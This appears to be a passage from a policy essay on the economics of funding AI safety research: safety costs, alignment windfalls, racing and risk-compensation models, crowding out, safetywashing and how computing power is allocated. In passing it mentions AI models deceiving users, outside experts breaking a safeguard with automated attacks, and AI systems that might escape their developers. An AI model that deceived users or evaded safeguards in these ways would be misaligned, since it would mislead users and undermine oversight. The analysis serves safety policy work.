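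Anthropic employees did this research, so it is not an example of what a grant achieved. The company had a strong reason to fund it because it was paying the 23.7%. But it also drew on outside work. The researchers trace linear probes to a 2016 paper by Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio, and they thank AISI, its American counterpart and FAR.AI for testing versions of the system. Public and charitable funding had supported some of the people who helped make the safeguard cheaper and stronger.

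Developers that copy the design will still have recurring costs. A probe reads the internal numbers of one model, so each new model needs a new probe. Attackers will also keep looking for weaknesses. Testers spent about 1,700 hours on the final system without finding a method that worked on all eight target questions, but experts outside the main testing programme had broken the version with two classifiers, using automated tools and a great deal of effort. In Cotton-Barratt's terms, defending against such attacks is closer to computer security than to fireproofing, because somebody has to keep improving the safeguard even if the cost of running it falls by a factor of 29.

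### Alignment windfalls

Some safety methods earn the developer more than they cost. Supporters call these methods alignment windfalls, meaning investments that help with alignment and also raise a company's profits within about a year.

Training from human feedback is the standard example of a safety method that costs money to apply but can pay for itself. Leike reports an older comparison in which people preferred the answers of a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. OpenAI could therefore offer a better product with a model that was more than 130 times smaller and much cheaper to run.

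Interpretability tools could also serve both commercial and safety purposes. An engineer who can see why a model gives wrong answers about tax law may be able to correct it sooner, and the same tool might reveal that the model is deceiving its users. Elicit, which makes an AI research assistant, has argued that its own method serves both purposes too. The assistant breaks a research question into small steps that people can check separately, which customers value because they stake their reputations on the answers. Elicit has an obvious interest in promoting this view, but the reasoning applies to any product whose buyers care a lot about accuracy.

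Public money can be worth spending even on research that would make companies richer, because companies don't always know which research will be profitable. A start-up that releases a new version every few weeks has little time for an idea that might take two years to work, and a company that finds a profitable method has reason to keep it secret. A grant could pay for the research and make the result public.

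Windfalls are least likely when customers have little reason to pay for a safety measure, such as a safeguard against an AI system that might one day escape from its developer's computers. Funders who supported only windfalls would therefore neglect some of the most serious risks.

### What grants can do about each cost

The table sets out who usually pays each cost and how a research grant could help.

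| Cost | Who pays | What a research grant can do |
|---|---|---|
| New alignment research for each generation | Funders or developers | Pay for all of it, if the results arrive in time |
| Alignment training | Developer, for each model | Find cheaper methods; provide free code and data |
| Evaluation and safety cases | Developer, for each model or training run | Pay for shared tests, outside assessors and research on what a safety case needs |
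| Security | Developer, continuously | Pay for designs and tools that others can copy |
| Monitoring during training and testing | Developer, whenever it runs the models | Find cheaper and more accurate detectors |
| Delay | Developer, and customers who have to wait | Find quicker tests and prevent some halts, but not make up for lost time |
| Extra computation at each use | Developer, or customers through higher prices | Find methods that need less of it |
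| Refusals and worse answers | Customers, and the developer through lost sales | Find methods that do less damage |

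## How developers respond when safety research is paid for

A grant for safety research can make safety cheaper, but each developer decides what to do with the saving. It might adopt the method the research produced and release a safer model. It might instead build a more powerful model at the old level of risk, or cut its own safety budget. The developer might also find that the research is most useful for making its models more capable.

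### Racing with subsidised computing

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model a race to build a powerful AI system. Each developer buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety. If it uses $X_p$ for performance and $X_s$ for safety, it achieves

$$p = B X_p^{\beta} \qquad\qquad s = \frac{A X_s^{\alpha}}{p^{\theta}}$$

Here $p$ is the system's performance and $s$ is the odds that the developer avoids a disaster, so $s = 9$ means a 90% chance of avoiding one. $A$ and $B$ are the productivity of safety and performance work, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ determine how fast each grows with computing power. The safety tax is represented by $\theta$, which determines how much harder a system is to make safe as its performance rises.

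A developer's chance of winning equals its share of the industry's total performance. The winner collects a prize unless there is a disaster, in which case every developer bears a loss.

Suppose a government subsidises computing and each developer buys four times as much for both performance and safety. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both ½, performance doubles. The extra safety work also doubles $s$, but the higher performance divides it by $2^{\theta}$. With a small safety tax ($\theta$ = ½), the chance of avoiding a disaster rises from 90% to 93%. With a large tax ($\theta$ = 2), it falls to 82%.

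Jensen and colleagues found the same pattern when identical developers choose their own spending. Cheaper computing for everyone makes a disaster less likely if $\theta$ is below $\alpha/\beta$ and more likely if $\theta$ is above that ratio.

A modest subsidy for only one developer may also make the race more dangerous. If the subsidy is enormous, rivals can hardly compete, and the favoured developer can concentrate on safety. That result assumes the prize is fixed. A developer that wanted stronger AI for its own sake might keep trying to build it.

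Subsidising the more cautious developer can push a less cautious rival to cut corners to keep up. In many versions of the model where one developer fears a disaster more than the other, subsidising the less fearful one is safer. The researchers checked these regularities by solving the model for many sets of values, but did not prove them.

In the model in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner, but can raise or lower the risk of catastrophe. According to UChicago Harris (2026), extra resources are more likely to improve safety when there are few companies.

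Unlike a computing subsidy, a grant for safety research usually doesn't help developers build stronger models. In Jensen and colleagues' model, published research raises $A$ for everyone without changing the price of computing. They did not study this case, but their equations imply how developers would respond when disasters are already unlikely. Suppose $\alpha$ is ½, the odds against a developer causing a disaster are 100 to 1, and new research makes safety work eight times as productive. If developers changed nothing, the odds would improve to 800 to 1. But each developer now gains less from further safety work, so it cuts the computing power it uses for safety to about a quarter, and the odds still improve, but only to 400 to 1.

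Open publication also avoids favouring one company. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people who were behind in a simplified race were more likely to choose unsafe development. A subsidy that helps one developer pull ahead could put its rivals in that position, whereas a free safety method is available to every developer.

### Taking more risk when safety is cheaper

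In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that drivers had largely offset improvements in car safety by driving more dangerously. Economists call this risk compensation. *Notes on risk compensation* shows that it could happen with AI even with only one developer.

In a simple version, outsiders do an amount of safety work $S$, and the developer then chooses how capable to make its AI, $C$. The chance of avoiding a catastrophe is $e^{-C/S}$. If there is no catastrophe, the developer gets a benefit of $C + k$, where $k$ is how much better life without AI is than a catastrophe. The developer therefore maximises

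$$(C + k)\,e^{-C/S}$$

The best choice is $C = S - k$, or no AI if $S$ is below $k$. The table shows what happens when $k$ is 1, first with no limit on capability and then with a limit of 3.

| Outside safety work, $S$ | Chance of avoiding catastrophe, no limit | Chance of avoiding catastrophe, limit of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 61% | 61% |
| 4 | 47% | 47% |
| 8 | 42% | 69% |
| 30 | 38% | 90% |

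If a developer can always gain more by taking more risk, additional safety work makes a catastrophe more likely, because the developer then builds things it would otherwise have considered too dangerous. If those gains are limited, the danger first rises and then falls as safety work increases, as it did with aeroplanes. If planes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes, hardly anyone would fly and few people would die in crashes. Once flying was common, further safety work made each flight much safer, because airlines had little to gain from flying recklessly.

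Racing drivers, who can win by going slightly faster, seem to increase their risk-taking more than ordinary drivers do when their cars become safer. A developer in a close race may be more like a racing driver than an airline, but *Notes on risk compensation* takes no position on how large the effect is for AI.

Robert Trager, a co-author of the computing-subsidy model, has also studied this problem in settings where several companies compete. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes a scenario in which researchers discover a cheap way to align many AI systems and tell every company about it. A few years later, the systems on sale are as risky as before, because each company has used the discovery to build a more capable system that it would previously have thought too dangerous.

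Companies that are already building the most capable systems they can have little room to take more risk, so a safety improvement reduces the danger. Safety research may therefore do the most good at the companies that care least about safety, provided they use it. At companies that had been holding back, added risk-taking could cancel out a small improvement, but a large enough one would still help. In the model, a safety discovery can even raise total risk, but Modeling Cooperation considers the necessary assumptions highly unlikely to hold in practice.

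Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, calculates how much of the benefit from better safety research is lost when developers respond by speeding up. In the main scenario, three developers race through the most dangerous period of AI development in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If safety research became 25% more productive and they kept the same speed, the risk would fall to 63%. But they respond by raising the share of their computing power that goes to capability research from 50% to 61%, so the risk falls only to 66%. For this and larger improvements, the faster race cancels between 26% and 34% of the safety gain. The inputs are assumed, not measured, but the calculation shows that most of the benefit can remain even when developers speed up.

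Better safety research might also slow the race. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that risk a shared disaster whenever the leader's technology gets ahead of safety knowledge. Faster safety progress makes it easier for them to hold back without government intervention, because a company that pauses can safely continue sooner. But even if safety knowledge advanced almost as fast as the companies could, each might still race because it expected the other to.

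### Whether outside money replaces companies' own

Crowding out occurs when a company spends less on safety because somebody else is paying. A developer that learns about a grant before setting its safety budget can move some of its own money to other uses. If the budget is already fixed when the grant arrives, the grant adds to total safety spending.

Evidence from other industries is mixed. Paul David, Bronwyn Hall and Andrew Toole reviewed 33 sets of results in *Is Public R&D a Complement or Substitute for Private R&D?* (2000), and about a third showed public money replacing private money. The effect is hard to measure because governments tend to choose promising companies, which might have increased their research anyway.

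Two studies of the same American programme, which gives research grants to small businesses, reached very different conclusions. Scott Wallsten estimated in 2000 that the grants replaced companies' own research spending dollar for dollar. Sabrina Howell (2017), in *Financing Innovation*, used the Department of Energy's rankings of applicants to compare companies that narrowly won a grant with companies that narrowly missed one. A first grant of about $150,000 raised a company's chance of later getting venture capital from 10% to 19%. Howell's comparison is more convincing because the two groups were similar, but it measures investment in young companies that were short of money, whereas frontier developers can raise billions without a grant.

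Enrico Moretti, Claudia Steinwender and John Van Reenen studied larger companies and whole industries in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*. They used changes in defence spending, which governments make mostly for military reasons, to isolate the effect of public money. When government-funded research in an industry rose by 10%, companies' own research spending rose by about 5%.

In these studies the government paid companies, whereas most alignment grants go to universities and non-profits. Ashish Arora, Sharon Belenzon and colleagues offer a closer comparison in *The Effect of Public Science on Corporate R&D* (2023), which follows changes in American research budgets caused by the political make-up of congressional committees. Established companies hardly responded to new scientific knowledge by itself. University training of scientists encouraged innovation in companies, but inventions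 from universities and public institutes reduced companies' own research.

If AI developers behave similarly, a theoretical paper on alignment will probably not crowd out much of their own safety spending, while a finished safety tool might. Crowding out does harm when the money leaves safety altogether, but it isn't always a loss. Apollo Research, for example, could use its engineers for something else once it had adopted Inspect.

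Too little is known about developers' own safety spending to show whether they cut it when others fund the research. Anthropic estimated that about 6% of its research computing went to safety in one week of 2026, as Gan notes in a separate paper on how developers allocate computing power. Staff labelled the work as best they could, and one week can't show a trend. In 2023, OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to aligning superintelligence over four years, but it disbanded the team in 2024. Outside funding grew fastest after that, so it probably doesn't explain the decision. Funders would learn much more if developers published comparable figures every year.

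### Safety research that makes models more capable

Paul Christiano and other researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed training from human feedback partly as a step towards aligning more advanced systems. OpenAI then used it to train ChatGPT, whose success led to a rush of investment. Critics argue that safety researchers, who feared a race between AI developers, had helped to start it.

Christiano replied in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023) that RLHF had made less difference than critics thought, because simpler techniques, such as training models to imitate good answers, worked nearly as well. He added that holding RLHF back might have led people to underestimate AI for longer and then face a more sudden change. The dispute is hard to settle because nobody can observe what would have happened without RLHF. RLHF may also have caused risk compensation, with developers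 releasing more capable models than they otherwise would have because more reliable models are easier to release.

A developer can also present ordinary progress as safety progress. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested how closely safety scores follow general capability. They used tests of mathematics, knowledge and reasoning to give each of 26 chat models a single capability score. They ranked the models by capability and by each safety test, and calculated how well the rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% would mean identical rankings, and the researchers treated anything below 40% as low.

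Scores on two popular tests of alignment with human preferences, MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, correlated strongly with capabilities (78.7% and 62.1%, respectively). Capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, so the alignment tests were measuring much the same thing as the capability tests. The computing power used in training predicted the alignment scores about equally well.

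The study gives funders a reason to be careful about what they pay to improve, because if a score rises whenever models become more capable, developers will raise it without a grant. The study doesn't prove that alignment research makes models more capable. Both tests measure which answers people like, or which answers an AI grader predicts they will like, and people like competent answers. A model could do well on either test and still deceive its users in a situation the test didn't cover.

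Later work has found aspects of safety that do not simply improve with capability. Some of the same researchers helped create MASK, the honesty test that xAI used on Grok 4, and reported in 2025 that larger models had more accurate beliefs but were no more honest about them. Greater capability also can't explain the gains from Geodesic's alignment pretraining, because the pretraining slightly lowered the model's scores on general tests.

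Some funders try to exclude work that is mainly about improving capabilities. The US National Science Foundation's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme ruled out proposals that would improve safety mainly as a side effect of better performance on standard tasks. AISI's five published criteria for the first stage of the Alignment Project don't address this directly, although reviewers could have considered it.

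A funder could also require grant recipients to report how closely their safety measure correlates with capability, as Ren and colleagues recommend for new safety tests. They found it hard to predict which tests would be independent of capability, so a reviewer who has only a written proposal may guess wrong.

A useful test for funding a project is whether it would improve safety more than capability, compared with what developers would have done anyway. This is better than rejecting everything that might improve a model, which would rule out alignment windfalls. A better detector of deception would probably pass the test. A general improvement in training speed would be less likely to pass, even if the project offered some hope of making models safer.

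### Moving computing power into safety research

Some safety research needs a frontier developer's own chips. In Gan's allocation model, a single developer divides its chips among capability research, safety research and customers. Gan measures the burden of this safety research by the services that customers lose. The three shares start at 50%, 5% and 45%. As in the racing model, the dangerous period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. A regulator then looks for the division that minimises the risk without taking more than a set amount of service from customers or delaying any advance in capability by more than 12 months.

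More computing power brings diminishing returns. If the safety share is $s$, safety researchers learn at this multiple of their starting rate:

$$y(s) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{s}{0.05}}$$

Doubling the share of computing power dedicated to safety research from 5% to 10% speeds up learning by only about a fifth. Half of the learning at 5% needs no dedicated computing power. For example, staff learn by watching the models in use.

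Taking chips from capability research gives safety researchers more time before each more capable model arrives, but it also exposes the world to the dangers of existing models for longer. In the main scenario, the extra research time matters more than the longer exposure, so chips taken from capability research reduce risk by 25% more than the same number taken from customers.

If the chips for safety research come from those serving customers, customers lose service immediately. If they come from capability research, customers wait longer for better models and for the chips that will become available when that research is finished. Which loss is smaller depends on how many of those chips customers could use. Gan calculates that if customers would eventually get more than 63.5% of the computing power, the chips for safety should come from customers now. If they would get less, some should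 come from capability research too.

The answer also depends on how much service the regulator is willing to sacrifice. As customers lose more chips, each remaining chip becomes more valuable to them, so a more ambitious safety programme should take more from capability research. Early safety research protects against more of the later danger. It also takes less service away from customers, because models are weaker then and the developer has fewer chips.

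In the main scenario, a developer that gives up the equivalent of about two months of customer service can devote a steady 14.8% of its computing power to safety, which reduces the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 58%. If the developer instead starts with more than a third of its computing power in safety and lowers that share over time, the same sacrifice reduces the risk to 51%. With a starting risk of 25%, the second approach reduces it to 14%.

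If safety research also makes models more capable, it causes less delay and customers lose less, so a regulator could require more of it. In Gan's model, a regulator that has to commit to fixed shares before knowing whether such gains exist can end up with risk 5.9 percentage points higher than under the best informed choice. Uncertainty about how productive safety research is adds at most 0.15 points when there are no capability gains. Funders therefore have a reason to measure how safety research affects capabilities, besides the fear of speeding up the race.

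The full price of this research to a funder is higher than the rental price of the chips. A grant can compensate a developer for lost sales, but as long as the supply of chips is fixed, customers still lose service or the next model arrives later. Gan measures services with an index rather than in dollars, so a funder can't use the model to calculate how large a grant should be. Research on small open-weight models avoids most of these losses because it doesn't need a frontier developer's chips.

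Anthropic's accounts suggest that taking chips from capability research would cost it less than taking them from customers. In Gan's model, this is true whenever capability research makes up more than about 64% of spending on computing, however many chips customers could use. At least 73% of Anthropic's computing spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers. That figure includes free users and internal use, so the share for capability research could be below 64%.

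But a developer in a race least wants to slow down its capability research. In Gan's racing model, when every developer must devote 25% of its computing power to safety, they all put the remaining 75% into capability research. That leaves none for serving customers, an extreme result that arises because the model omits the income customers bring. The requirement lowers the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 54%, and the risk would fall to 4% if a common rule also limited capability research.
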